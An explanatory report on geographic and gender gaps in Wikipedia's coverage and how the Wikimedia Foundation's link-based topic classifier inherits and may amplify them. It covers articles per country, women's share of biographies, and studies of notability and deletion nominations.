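# Geographic and gender bias in Wikipedia, and how topic classifiers inherit and amplify it

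## How Wikipedia's articles are sorted into topics

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write in about 350 language editions. Its coverage is uneven. Some countries have far more articles than others, and only about one in five biographies in the English edition is about a woman. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, sorts articles into 64 topics with a classifier, a program trained on tags that volunteers on the English edition had placed. In *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia*, Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper (2021) had people check the classifier's output. Every article in one sample for the topic "Northern Africa" belonged there, but every one was about Morocco. The researchers could not tell whether the edition sampled had little about the rest of the region or the classifier had failed to find it.

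### Articles, links and Wikidata

Each *language edition* of Wikipedia has its own editors, who decide what to write about. The French edition, for example, is not a translation of the English one. In January 2021, Johnson and colleagues counted 55.7 million articles across all editions, covering about 20.4 million different subjects, with another 250,000 articles added each month. Almost half of the articles in other languages had no English counterpart.

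*Wikidata*, a database that volunteers also edit, links Wikipedia's language editions. It gives each subject one identifier (Chicago is Q1297) and lists every article on that subject, in any language, under that identifier. It also stores facts such as a person's gender and citizenship.

A reader can often guess what an article is about just from its links to other articles. In January 2021, the English article on City Bureau, a civic journalism non-profit in Chicago, had 19 links, which led to other journalistic institutions and to places around Chicago. Replacing each link with the Wikidata identifier of the article it leads to makes the list independent of language, so a Polish article on City Bureau with links to the same places and institutions would produce the same list. Since 99.71 per cent of all articles contain at least one link, a program that uses only links can handle nearly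 all of Wikipedia, though it has little information about articles with only two or three.

### Tags from volunteers

Editors have several ways of grouping articles, and some language editions use them far more than others. The best known is the category, a label at the foot of the page. In December 2020, the English edition had 1.5 million categories for its 6.2 million articles. The Wu Chinese edition, with about 20 active editors, had 6,990 categories for 41,231 articles, and many of those articles had no category. Even in editions with many categories, they work poorly for sorting articles into broad topics, because the category network contains loops and needs careful pruning to trace a narrow category up to a broad subject.

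The classifier relies instead on tags from *WikiProjects*, groups of volunteer editors who each look after one subject, such as medicine, and tag the articles that belong to it so that they can assess and improve them. The tag sits on the article's talk page, where editors discuss their work, so most readers never see it. In *Build a taxonomy for "impactful topics"*, an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, foundation staff gave two reasons for building on these tags: editors already organise their work by WikiProject, and the tags make good training data.

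A fixed table maps the WikiProjects to the 64 topics, which include Mathematics, Biography, Women (for biographies of women) and Northern Africa. An article can have several topics or none. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Machine learning models/Production/Language agnostic link-based article topic*, the classifier's model card (its public description), gives the example of Mount Everest, which might reasonably fall under South Asia, East Asia, Sports, and Earth and the Environment. In December 2020, this mapping gave 96 per cent of English articles at least one topic, and the average was 2.5. The topics vary widely in size, with 1,862,363 English articles counted as biographies and 10,043 as Libraries and Information.

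All of these labels come from the English edition. Only 92 editions had a page describing WikiProjects when Johnson and colleagues checked. Wikidata carries the English labels over to articles on the same subjects in other languages, but an article without an English counterpart gets no label.

### Learning from labelled examples

Classifiers are necessary because tags don't cover every article. In the December 2020 data, about 25 million articles had links but no label, so a program must estimate their topics from the articles themselves.

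It learns to do so by *training*. Researchers feed it labeled articles, 27.2 million in this case, and at each step its internal numbers are adjusted slightly to bring its output closer to the labels. The program finds whatever regularities separate the articles that editors tagged as, for example, North African from the ones they did not, without anyone writing a rule, and applies them to other articles. Some of these regularities are unintended. If editors tag a country's footballers diligently and its poets rarely, a program trained on their tags will tend to find the footballers and miss the poets.

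The classifier, or *topic model*, gives each topic a score between 0 and 1. A topic is assigned when its score passes the *threshold*, which is 0.5 by default. The model card lists sample scores for the English article on the Mexican painter Frida Kahlo: 0.863 for Biography, 0.516 for North America, 0.477 for Visual Arts and 0.275 for Women. At the default threshold, the article is assigned to Biography and North America, but a search for visual artists or for women would not return it. The scores measure how confident the model is, not how relevant a topic is to the article, and the Wikimedia Foundation advises that some topics and languages may need a different threshold.

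### Precision and recall

A classifier can err by assigning a topic wrongly or by failing to assign it, and each kind of error has its own measure. *Precision* is the share of articles given a topic that really belong to it. *Recall* is the share of articles belonging to a topic that the model finds. To measure both, Johnson and colleagues held back 2,417,700 labelled articles from training, ran the model on them and compared its output with the labels. For Northern Africa, at a threshold of 0.5, they got these counts:

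| | Labelled Northern Africa | Not labelled Northern Africa |
|---|---|---|
| **Model assigned the topic** | 11,847 | 3,437 |
| **Model did not assign it** | 8,697 | 2,393,719 |

Precision, from the top row, is 11,847 / (11,847 + 3,437) = 0.775. Recall, from the left column, is 11,847 / (11,847 + 8,697) = 0.577. When the model put an article in Northern Africa, it was right about three times in four, but it missed more than four in ten of the articles that carried the label. The overall percentage of correct answers does not reveal these errors. It is 99.5 per cent, and a program that never assigned Northern Africa to any article would still reach 99.2 per cent.

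Lowering the threshold moves articles from the bottom row to the top. Recall rises, and precision usually falls because the added articles have lower scores.

In such a table, an article "belongs" to a topic only if a relevant WikiProject has tagged it. If no WikiProject for the region has tagged an article about a Libyan town, the model is marked wrong for assigning Northern Africa and right for not assigning it. The table also excludes articles that nobody has written.

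### From words to links

The topic model began as a way to find reviewers for new drafts. An early task on Wikimedia Phabricator proposed a program to predict which WikiProjects would eventually tag a draft, so that someone who knew the subject could look it over. Sumit Asthana and Aaron Halfaker published a model of this kind in 2018, in *With few eyes, all hoaxes are deep*. This is the *text-based* topic model, which takes the words of the article as input. According to Wikimedia's 2022 *ORES* documentation, the foundation used ORES, its machine-learning service at the time, to run one version for first drafts and another for existing articles.

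A text-based model has to be trained separately for each language. When engineers first planned to let people search Wikipedia by topic, ORES could score only English articles. Their stopgap, described on Wikimedia Phabricator, was to copy each English article's scores to its counterparts in other editions, which left articles on subjects missing from English Wikipedia without scores. Text-based models for other languages followed one at a time, and by autumn 2020 there were models for five languages.

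Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper built the *link-based* topic model to avoid this. It keeps the 64 topics and the English tags, but it takes an article's links as input, represented as Wikidata identifiers, so one model serves every edition. In October and November 2020, people who knew Arabic, Czech, English, French or Vietnamese Wikipedia judged both models on ten random articles per topic in each language. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Link-based and text-based topic evaluations October 2020* (2020) records their notes. The link-based model did at least as well overall, and the foundation adopted it. The Moroccan articles appeared in this test.

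Wikipedia's search switched gradually from text-based to link-based topic predictions. Under the plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, a link-based prediction would replace a text-based one only when somebody next edited the page, and the threshold would be 0.5 for every topic. An engineer confirmed in Wikimedia Phabricator's *The Search/articletopic page at Wikitech appears to be out of date* that by early 2025 the search index was taking its updates from the link-based model. According to the model card, the model was last trained in November 2022.

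A second version of the topic model exists as a prototype. Its designers want to take gender from Wikidata and leave geography to a separate *country model*, a rule-based tool that the foundation has already deployed to assign countries to articles. Work on releasing the new topic model stalled in September 2025. Isaac Johnson wrote in *Support for topic infrastructure work* that many teams would benefit from the model, but none of them owned it or was in a position to take the lead.

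### Who uses the topics

Anyone can filter Wikipedia's search results by predicted topic by typing "articletopic:" followed by the topic's name. Editors use topics to list articles that need work, to alert people who know a subject to new articles about it, and to look for gaps in coverage. Researchers use them to compare language editions, for example to see whether articles about East Asia are better in French or Japanese.

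The researchers mainly intended the topic model for suggesting articles to new editors, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Language-Agnostic Topic Modeling*. Newcomer Tasks, a feature that offers beginners easy first edits, asks them to choose their interests and then picks matching articles. Its menu is less detailed than the model's own scheme. The version in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Onboarding* has 39 entries, only one of them for Africa, so a beginner interested in Tunisia can't choose anything more specific. Content Translation, a tool for translating articles from one language edition into another, also filters its suggestions by topic.

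Readers are the latest group to use the topics. In 2026 the foundation's Android developers designed a screen where new users of the Wikipedia app pick topics that interest them. A matching feed for iPhones reached test builds in August, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[L] For You Feed*. Developers also looked into showing people new articles on their chosen topics, but found few to show. Over 24 hours in July 2026, the English edition gained fifteen articles that the model placed under biology and twelve under visual arts, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Spike] New articles by topic*. With so few articles, missing even a few noticeably changes what a reader sees.

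### From the world to the screen

Skew can enter at every step between the subjects in the world and a suggestion on someone's screen. Wikipedia has articles about some of those subjects, and some of those articles have tags. A model trained on the tags makes predictions, which people then use.

A hypothetical Tunisian novelist, a woman well known at home, would be more likely to get a Wikipedia article if published sources on her work existed in a language that a willing editor reads. Wikipedia has a *coverage gap* if women like her, or Tunisians, have fewer articles than expected from a stated baseline, such as their share of published novelists.

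Even if she has an article, it may not be tagged. English WikiProjects cannot tag an article that exists only in Arabic or French, and the editors who look after Tunisia, literature or women's biographies may not have reached one that exists in English. A *tag gap* is a shortage of tags on existing articles that belong to a topic. A topic can have a wide tag gap even when its coverage gap is narrow.

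The topic model, which has trained on few articles like hers, may then give her article a score of 0.4 for Northern Africa. That is below the default threshold, so the model doesn't assign the topic. If such errors affected everyone equally, the predictions would be no more skewed than the tags. The model produces *amplification* when its predictions are more skewed than the tags.

Finally, a beginner asks Newcomer Tasks for articles about Africa. The article about the novelist does not come up, and the beginner improves another one. The beginner cannot tell from the suggestions whether the novelist's article is missing from Wikipedia or only from the list.

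## Which countries and regions Wikipedia covers, and how much

Across all language editions, Wikipedia has about 7.7 million articles connected with the United States and about 68,000 connected with Tunisia. Both figures depend on what counts as a connection. An article about a Tunisian village belongs to Tunisia, but an article about a film that a Tunisian director made in France could belong to Tunisia, France or both. Researchers decide such cases from coordinates, Wikidata facts, categories or links, and each method favours different articles.

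### Assigning an article to a country

The first large maps of Wikipedia relied on coordinates. Editors attach a latitude and longitude to articles about villages, monuments and battlefields, and a program looks up which country contains the point. This works well for small places, but most articles have no coordinates. About 20 per cent of articles in the English edition and 12 per cent in the Italian one have them, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographic intersections of languages in Wikipedia*. A single point also represents a large area poorly, so *Not at Home on the Range* (2019), a comparison of urban and rural coverage, left out articles about anything larger than a county.

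Wikidata records people's citizenship and the country of origin of many works. Counting articles by citizenship includes people, such as novelists, whose articles have no coordinates, but it omits places such as villages and anyone whose citizenship no editor has entered.

Searching by category finds more of the articles about a region than searching by coordinates. A program can start from every category with "Italian" in its name, collect the articles in it and work down through the subcategories. Miquel-Ribé and Laniado (2018), in *Wikipedia Cultural Diversity Dataset*, used this method among others to find the articles in each edition about the places where people speak its language, but they treated a category match as weak evidence. *Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015) used two samples, one of articles with coordinates in Okinawa and one from categories with "Okinawa"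 in their names, because a search that finds everything about a region also brings in articles with little to do with it.

Links can connect an article to a region even if it has no coordinates. In Miquel-Ribé and Laniado's data, 86.5 per cent of the links to the Italian edition's article on Parmigiano Reggiano come from articles firmly connected to Italy or another Italian-speaking area. The Wikimedia Foundation's plan for a country tool, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Develop an approach to infer which countries are associated* (2020), cited the football club FC Barcelona as a case where a program could infer the country with high accuracy.

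Two careful people may disagree about which countries to assign to an article. When Isaac Johnson checked the foundation's country model by hand, he assigned the United Kingdom to a painter who had moved from there to the United States at age eight, while the model had assigned only the United States.

### Articles per country and per person

The country model combines Wikidata facts, categories and links. In 2024 the foundation ran it on every article in every language edition, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine evaluation strategy for article-country model* lists the totals. The table below compares some of these totals with the United Nations' population estimates for 2024, in rounded figures.

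| Country | Articles, all editions | Population (millions) | Articles per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,663,219 | 345.4 | 22 |
| France | 3,082,505 | 66.5 | 46 |
| India | 1,173,213 | 1,451 | 0.8 |
| Norway | 857,431 | 5.6 | 153 |
| Morocco | 182,282 | 38.1 | 4.8 |
| Egypt | 175,477 | 116.5 | 1.5 |
| Algeria | 135,612 | 46.8 | 2.9 |
| Nigeria | 116,372 | 232.7 | 0.5 |
| Tunisia | 68,053 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
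| Sudan | 37,684 | 50.4 | 0.7 |
| Libya | 36,258 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

These totals count a subject with articles in forty languages forty times, and count an article about two countries once for each. A country's total therefore reflects both how many of its subjects have articles and how many language editions cover them.

Wikipedia has 857,431 articles about Norway, about seven times as many as the 116,372 about Nigeria, though Norway has 5.6 million people and Nigeria has 232.7 million. That is 153 articles per 1,000 Norwegians and 0.5 per 1,000 Nigerians, a ratio of roughly 300 to one. The 48 countries of sub-Saharan Africa combined have about 1.6 million articles, fewer than Italy's 1.8 million.

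Northern African countries rank differently by total articles and by articles per person. Morocco and Egypt have almost the same number of articles, but Egypt has three times the population, so Morocco has about three times as many articles per person. Tunisia and Libya have far fewer articles than Morocco but slightly more per person. Morocco accounts for 29 per cent of the combined total for the six Northern African countries in the table. If the edition behind the all-Moroccan sample had similar proportions, ten Moroccan articles in a row would be extremely unlikely, but a single edition can differ a good deal from the total.

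These counts come from a model that rarely assigns a wrong country but missed about a quarter of the right ones in a hand-checked sample. Its least certain assignments, those based on links alone, make up 17 per cent of Norway's total and 10 per cent of Nigeria's. Removing them would narrow the gap in articles per person only to about 280 to one. Even if the model had found every Norwegian article and only one Nigerian article in ten, Norway would still have about thirty times as many per person. The smaller differences within Northern Africa are less certain, and for some tiny territories the totals are a poor measure of how much Wikipedia covers them. The model assigned 72 per cent of Vatican City's articles from links alone, many of them about Catholic priests who worked elsewhere.

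### Earlier maps and newer measurements

Mark Graham and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute mapped the articles with coordinates in 44 language editions as of November 2012. Slightly more than half of the 3,336,473 articles lay inside a circle containing about 2.5 per cent of the world's land, according to the institute's *Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia*. The New Statesman (2014) reported that Europe and North America had 84 per cent of the articles, and that Antarctica had 14,959, more than any country in Africa. In the 2024 predictions, five African countries have more articles than Antarctica: South Africa, Morocco, Egypt, Algeria and Nigeria. Part of that change comes from the method, since the predictions also count articles about people, films and football clubs.

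The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wikipedia's Global Geography* (2019) used more than 7 million geotags from about 300 language editions. That was ten times as many geotags as in the institute's first map, which covered only English. The added languages explain some of the increase, and the institute attributed the rest to real growth in coverage. Western and Central Europe and North America still had far denser coverage than most other regions.

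A *disparity ratio* expresses such a skew by dividing a group's share of the articles or records by its share of a baseline such as world population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. Quartz's *North America and Europe are writing history on Wikipedia* reported that Europe had nearly 60 per cent of articles with coordinates and around 10 per cent of the world's people, a ratio of about 6. Asia, with 60 per cent of the people and under 10 per cent of the articles, has a ratio below 0.17.

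Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, calculated ratios for people by comparing the Wikidata records of 6.5 million people, downloaded in August 2026, with population figures. She compared citizenship and birthplace, among other facts, and classed any ratio below 0.5 or above 2 as severe. The ratio was 5.50 for nationalities of Western Europe and North America, 0.27 for those of the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and 0.07 for rural birthplaces.

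The direction of these results is clear, but two of the ratios do not match the shares printed beside them. Western countries had 53 per cent of citizenship statements and 14 per cent of world population, which gives a ratio of 3.8, not the printed 5.50. Kronk may have used a narrower definition of the West for that calculation, since 5.50 implies a baseline of 9.6 per cent. For rural birthplaces, 2.48 per cent against a baseline of 27.4 per cent gives 0.09, which also differs from the printed ratio.

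Missing records affect the result more than the arithmetic does. Only 38 per cent of the people had any citizenship statement. Another 508,270 had a birthplace that Kronk could not classify as urban or rural, in some cases because Wikidata had no coordinates for it. Villages are probably more likely than cities to lack coordinates. If all of those birthplaces were rural, the rural share would rise from 2.5 to 24 per cent, close to the baseline. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that much of the apparent shortage of rural-born people could come from missing data about people already in Wikidata.

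Wikidata also includes many people who have no Wikipedia article in any language. *Demographic disparity in Wikipedia coverage* (2025) instead measured the articles themselves, using more than a million biographies in the twelve largest editions between 2010 and 2020. For each person, it recorded how many editions had an article, how long the articles were and how far their content agreed. Coverage improved on average over the decade, but people of some underrepresented nationalities were still covered less.

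Article length matters because a two-sentence article and a twenty-page one each add one to a count. Counts of Wikidata records have the same problem. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) compared the detail in records of Brazilian and French oil paintings, and found that 48 per cent of the Brazilian records fell into a group with very little information, while none of the French ones did.

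### Why some countries have so few articles

Most people who write about places on Wikipedia live in a few rich countries. Graham, Ralph Straumann and Bernie Hogan traced edits made up to February 2013 and found that nearly half of the edits to articles about places came from the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany and Italy. The Netherlands had more editors than all of Africa, according to the University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is 'shaped by Wikipedia editors'* (2015). Newer public evidence is thinner. In *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, Baker and Al Sawadi (2026) looked at 800 pairs, each made up of an article and one of its most active editors. Where they had location data, 67.9 per cent of the pairs involved an editor in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. Their sample was small and deliberately heavy in controversial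 subjects. The foundation has better data. According to *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020), it can infer an editor's country from their internet address and keeps monthly counts.

In the 2013 data, editors in low-income countries were more likely to write about richer, better-connected places than about their own, so having more editors in those countries would not automatically lead to more articles about them.

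Graham and his colleagues (2014), in *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?*, built a statistical model that predicts the number of articles about a country from its population, its broadband access and the number of edits that come from it. These factors explained a large part of the variation, including much of the shortage in sub-Saharan Africa, but most of the Middle East and North Africa had fewer articles than predicted. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both rich and well connected, were far below their predicted numbers. Graham and Hogan (2014), in *Uneven Openness*, still recommended wider broadband access as the main remedy for the region, while allowing for local exceptions. The two Gulf states suggest that broadband alone would not be enough.

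Editors also need published sources to cite, because Wikipedia bans original research. A fact that everyone in a town knows cannot go into an article until someone has published it. Johnson and Lescak argue in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that Wikipedia inherits the biases of published sources, and that editors whose languages have few accessible sources often have to rely on outsiders' accounts. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of software that writes Wikipedia text, describes this difficulty among editors who write in African languages. Graham suspects that sparse coverage perpetuates itself, because adding to an existing article is easier than starting one, and places with many articles attract more work.

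Wikipedia's notability rules usually require coverage in reliable published sources before a subject can have its own article, so a shortage of sources leads to a shortage of articles. Language editions differ over which sources are reliable, so the same mayor or singer may qualify in one edition and not in another. Species qualify more easily because the criteria for them are simple, and bots have written many of the articles. As a result, species articles make up a substantial part of Wikipedia, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, though few of them attract much attention from readers or editors.

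Bots have also written articles about places. Johnson and Lescak mention a 2005 comparison of language editions that left out English because a bot had generated 36,000 of its geographic articles. Many of those articles had barely changed a decade later. Such a bot inserts facts from a database, such as a town's population and neighbours, into a standard text, so it can only add towns that the database lists. A country with a detailed public census can therefore gain thousands of short articles without gaining any editors.

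Finally, editors write about where they live. Miquel-Ribé and Laniado estimated the share of each edition that concerns the places where people speak its language, along with the people and traditions of those places:

| Language edition | Articles in 2018 | Share about its own region |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1,110,617 | 51.0% |
| English | 5,676,573 | 44.2% |
| German | 2,195,308 | 33.7% |
| Swahili | 42,422 | 19.0% |
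| Zulu | 1,111 | 14.2% |

This calculation counts 90 territories for English, including former colonies where it is an official language, so the English edition's share is not comparable with the Japanese edition's. In earlier work by the same researchers on the 40 largest editions, articles about an edition's own region averaged a quarter of its content, and most had no counterpart in any other edition. Large editions therefore add far more of these articles than small ones. The Japanese edition has more than 500,000, which is half of its content, while the Swahili edition has about 8,000, which is a fifth.

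African countries get little of this benefit. Only 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active languages in June 2025 were African, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). Much of the writing about Africa is in English instead. Quartz also found more articles in English than in Arabic about almost every Arabic-speaking country in the Middle East.

Constructed languages such as Esperanto have no home country, so their Wikipedia editions offer a rough check on this explanation. *Constructing a Common Ground* (2024) found that most geographic articles in these editions were about Europe, except in Novial, where Africa had the most. A home region cannot explain the European majority, although where the editors live might.

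### How the baseline changes the gap

Nobody has settled how many articles a country should have. The Wikimedia Foundation began planning a knowledge gaps index in 2019 and now tracks the geography of articles every month, according to Meta-Wiki's *Knowledge Gaps Index/Measurement/Content*. The monthly counts show whether coverage is growing, but judging whether it is too small requires a baseline.

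Coverage is usually compared with population, on the view that people everywhere have an equal claim to a place in an encyclopedia. This comparison suits biographies better than articles about mountains. Antarctica has 114,809 articles and no permanent population, but nobody would call it overcovered for that reason. Today's population is also the wrong comparison for people who lived long ago. Europe and North America had 18.75 per cent of the world's people in 1820, according to *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025), which uses biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900. Comparing Kronk's 53 per cent with that figure instead of today's 14 per cent lowers the Western ratio from 3.8 to 2.8, so most of the skew remains.

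Counting only internet users makes a bigger difference. If every Norwegian and four in ten Nigerians were online, the gap between the two countries would fall from about 300:1 to about 120:1. This baseline makes sense for studying who could contribute, but it is harder to defend for studying what readers can learn, because a Nigerian town is no less worth describing when its residents lack internet access.

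Graham's model also adjusts for the number of edits from each country. With this adjustment, much of sub-Saharan Africa's shortage of articles disappears, while the shortage in the Middle East and North Africa stands out. These results are useful, but they show only whether a country has fewer articles than others with similar numbers of people, internet connections and edits. A lack of editors is one of the main causes of the gap, so adjusting for edits hides that part of it.

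Wikipedia's coverage of countries can track their wealth more closely than their population. George Mason University's *Dataset Maps* examined WikiANN, a collection of names taken from Wikipedia that researchers use to train language software. In its Afrikaans portion, population explained 15.5 per cent of the variation between countries, while economic output explained 46 per cent. These figures come from one small language edition and are based on names rather than articles.

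The number of articles per speaker is a natural measure of a different problem, how much people can read in their own language. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors publish, gives 160,000 articles in Hindi for 600 million speakers and 80,000 in Swahili for 100 million, or about 0.27 and 0.8 articles per 1,000 speakers. Yet Wikipedia has far more articles about India than about all of East Africa, and most of those about India are in languages other than Hindi. Hindi readers may find little about India in Hindi even where English coverage is good.

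The supply of published sources is the hardest baseline to apply, though many editors would consider it the fairest because their rules forbid them to write without sources. If Nigerian novelists have fewer articles than Norwegian novelists only because newspapers and scholars have written less about them, then Wikipedia has reproduced an existing gap. Nwachukwu and colleagues take a similar view of the paintings they studied, describing the difference as a disparity in representation that need not come from biased editors. But a fair count of sources would have to include Hausa newspapers, undigitised books and publications that are accepted in only some Wikipedia editions. Counting only what an editor in Europe can find online would make the coverage gap look smaller than it is.

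## How women and men are represented in Wikipedia biographies

In April 2026, 20.34 per cent of biographies on English Wikipedia were about women (432,400 of 2,125,458). The figure comes from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write about women missing from the encyclopedia. The group formed in July 2015, after its founders learned that the share had been only 15.53 per cent in October 2014. By mid-December 2024, the share had reached 20.003 per cent.

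The share of biographies about women rises slowly because most new biographies are still about men. In 2025 the edition gained 64,114 biographies, of which 28.3 per cent were about women, and the overall share rose by 0.26 percentage points. If every year were like 2025, women would reach 25 per cent of biographies in about 47 years and could never pass 28.3 per cent. Other large editions have similar shares. Huq and Ciampaglia (2024), in *Survival of the Notable*, cite earlier shares of between 17 and 23 per cent for the French, Arabic, Polish, Italian, Russian, German and Spanish editions.

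### How the count works

These counts take each person's gender from Wikidata, which the designers of the prototype topic model also want to use. Wikidata has one property for gender, with values such as "female", "male", "non-binary" and "transgender female". *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) reported that "female" and "male" covered more than 99.8 per cent of people in a 2019 sample of Americans born since 1950. A query for "female" alone misses anyone recorded as "transgender female", and non-binary people appear only in the total. So few people have these values that the overall share hardly changes. Most researchers leave them out for the same reason, so studies of the gender gap reveal little about how Wikipedia treats them.

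Including biographies with no recorded gender in the total lowers the women's share. Huq and Ciampaglia could not match 52,047 English biographies to a Wikidata record with the facts they needed. The women's share in their data was 19.8 per cent. Including the unmatched biographies would have put it between about 19 per cent, if all of them were about men, and about 22 per cent, if all were about women.

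Gaps in Wikidata also make the start of the trend uncertain. The 2014 figure came from a separate count of 1,445,021 biographies. The Wikidata-based count did not reach that total until 2017. The rise since then, from 16.78 per cent in January 2017 to 20.27 per cent at the end of 2025, is more reliable.

### Athletes and earlier generations

Sport accounts for most of the gap among younger people. In August 2023 Andrew Gray published counts of living people on English Wikipedia by decade of birth, with and without athletes, which WikiProject Women in Red reproduces:

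| Decade of birth | Women's share, everyone | Women's share, without athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| 1960s | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

About 85 per cent of the biographies of people born in the 1990s are about athletes, and four in five of those athletes are men. Women are the subjects of slightly more than half of the remaining biographies. The gap is still real, because editors chose to treat a very large number of professional footballers as worth an article and could have set a stricter standard. But writing more about women scientists would do little to change women's overall share of biographies for this generation.

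Athletes account for much less of the gap among people born in earlier generations, and history accounts for more. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, only 12 per cent of the biographies of people born before 1907 are about women. Few women of those generations could hold the offices or enter the professions that lead to a biography, and historians often ignored those who still did notable work.

### Who gets an article

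The Signpost observed in 2025 that people who write about the gender gap rarely say what share of biographies should be about women, though they often imply half. Half is the natural baseline for judging whether readers learn about women as often as about men. To tell whether editors treat women unfairly, researchers need to compare women and men with similar claims to an article.

Academics are useful for comparing coverage of men and women with similar achievements because their publications, citations and prizes are easy to count. *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia* (Venus, 2024) followed more than 32,000 economists from 2001 to 2019. Women were 53 per cent less likely than men to have a biography. Adjusting for measures of achievement mentioned in Wikipedia's notability guidelines, such as citations, prizes and editorial posts, reduced the gap to 9 per cent. The gap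 arose mostly because editors created fewer articles about women, and deletions explained little of it.

Venus's larger figure describes what a reader finds, while the smaller one comes closer to measuring how editors choose whom to write about. Neither figure shows whether economics itself is fair. If journals and prize committees undervalue women's work, adjusting for publications and prizes removes the effect of that unfairness from the result.

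The remaining 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gap changed. Editors outside gender-equality projects favoured men in the 2000s when choosing whom to write about, but have favoured neither men nor women since 2011. Editors in those projects favoured women, and the adjusted gap closed.

Among biology professors at American research universities, women are now more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar looked up 5,825 professors at 146 universities on English Wikipedia. In 2024, 197 of the 2,104 women (9.36 per cent) and 278 of the 3,721 men (7.47 per cent) had biographies, according to Dolan (2026), in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*. Until 2018, the percentage had been higher for men. Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women created since 2015.

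Whether women are overrepresented or underrepresented in these 475 biographies depends on the comparison group. Women are the subjects of 41.5 per cent of them, which is below their half of the population (a disparity ratio of 0.83) but above their 36.1 per cent share of the professors (a ratio of 1.15). The overrepresentation is greater among full professors, who have about 440 of the biographies. Women make up 30.09 per cent of full professors, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026), and 19.42 per cent of these women have a biography, compared with 12.66 per cent of the men.

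Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar conclude that men now need a stronger research record than women to get an article, partly because the men with biographies have more publications and citations on average. This is weak evidence, since the men have also had longer careers, and a few very eminent older men could raise the male average even if editors applied the same standard to everyone. In a better test, the researchers compared professors with similar records by sorting them into 13 groups by h-index, which combines the number of someone's papers with how often others cite them. Women and men with low scores were equally likely to have biographies, but in the nine higher groups, women were more likely to have one.

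The census covers only people who held these jobs in 2024, so the trend leaves out professors who had retired by then. This weakens the evidence for men's earlier lead more than it weakens the comparison for 2024.

A German survey of 1,839 professors by Lina Spagert, Zeynep İnal and Elke Wolf also found that women were more likely than men to have a biography on German Wikipedia, according to Bayer and Czarking0's August 2026 review of new research, *Women in blue?*. Women's odds of having a biography were about 40 per cent higher (a coefficient of 0.340) after adjustment for factors such as press coverage, awards and networking. The advantage appeared only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Professors chose whether to answer the online survey, so its sample is less reliable than the American census.

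Zhang and Terveen looked for the source of the gender gap in Wikidata, where 22 per cent of records about people were about women. For five academic professions in the United States (chemistry, psychology, sociology, computer science and economics), they compared the share of women in Wikidata with the share in the workforce and among winners of professional awards. Wikidata had a lower share of women than the workforce but about the same share as the award lists. Among award winners, women were about as likely as men to have a record.

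Their results suggest that the skew within these professions originated outside Wikidata. But with only five professions, their statistical test could easily miss a moderate difference, and award committees may themselves be biased. Wikidata also includes many people who have no Wikipedia article. Across all professions, Zhang and Terveen found that editors had added large numbers of people from male-dominated sports, such as American football, where 99.83 per cent of the records were about men.

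There is good recent evidence that editors no longer pass over women when deciding which professors in the United States and Germany to write about. That evidence does not cover politicians, musicians or people who died a century ago.

### Deletion nominations

When Donna Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, English Wikipedia had no article about her. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) reports that an editor had written one in March 2014, but someone flagged it for immediate deletion within six minutes, and it was soon deleted. Articles about the two men who shared the prize with her had existed since 2005.

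Less clear-cut cases go to a discussion page, Articles for Deletion. One editor nominates an article, others argue for about a week, and an administrator then keeps it, deletes it, merges it into another article or replaces it with a link to one.

Tripodi collected 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women were the subjects of more than 25 per cent of each month's nominations, but only 17 to 18 per cent of existing biographies. Editors kept about 25 per cent of the nominated women's biographies and 17 per cent of the men's. Tripodi treats a decision to keep an article as a sign that its subject was notable, and concludes that editors misjudge notable women as unimportant more often than notable men.

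Her comparison with existing biographies probably exaggerates the difference in nominations. New articles attract the most nominations, and women had about 26 per cent of the biographies that English Wikipedia gained from 2017 to 2019. Women's share of nominations looks unremarkable compared with that figure. The difference in keep rates is harder to dismiss, but it may have another explanation. Women in Red uses a bot that warns its members when someone nominates one of their articles for deletion, and they often add sources to save it, whereas many men's biographies may have no group doing this.

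Huq and Ciampaglia dealt with the age of articles directly. They followed 1,975,779 biographies from creation until nomination or November 2023, whichever came first, and used *survival analysis*, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the *hazard*, the rate at which editors nominate articles that have so far escaped nomination. Their model has the form

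hazard(t) = baseline(t) × exp(0.23 × woman + other factors),

where *t* is the time since the article's creation and *woman* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Since exp(0.23) is about 1.26, women's biographies reached nomination at a rate 26 per cent higher than men's of the same age. The other factors were the year of creation and whether the person was living, recently dead or historical. Editors nominated historical people much less often than living ones, but the relative disadvantage for women was about one and a half times as large among them.

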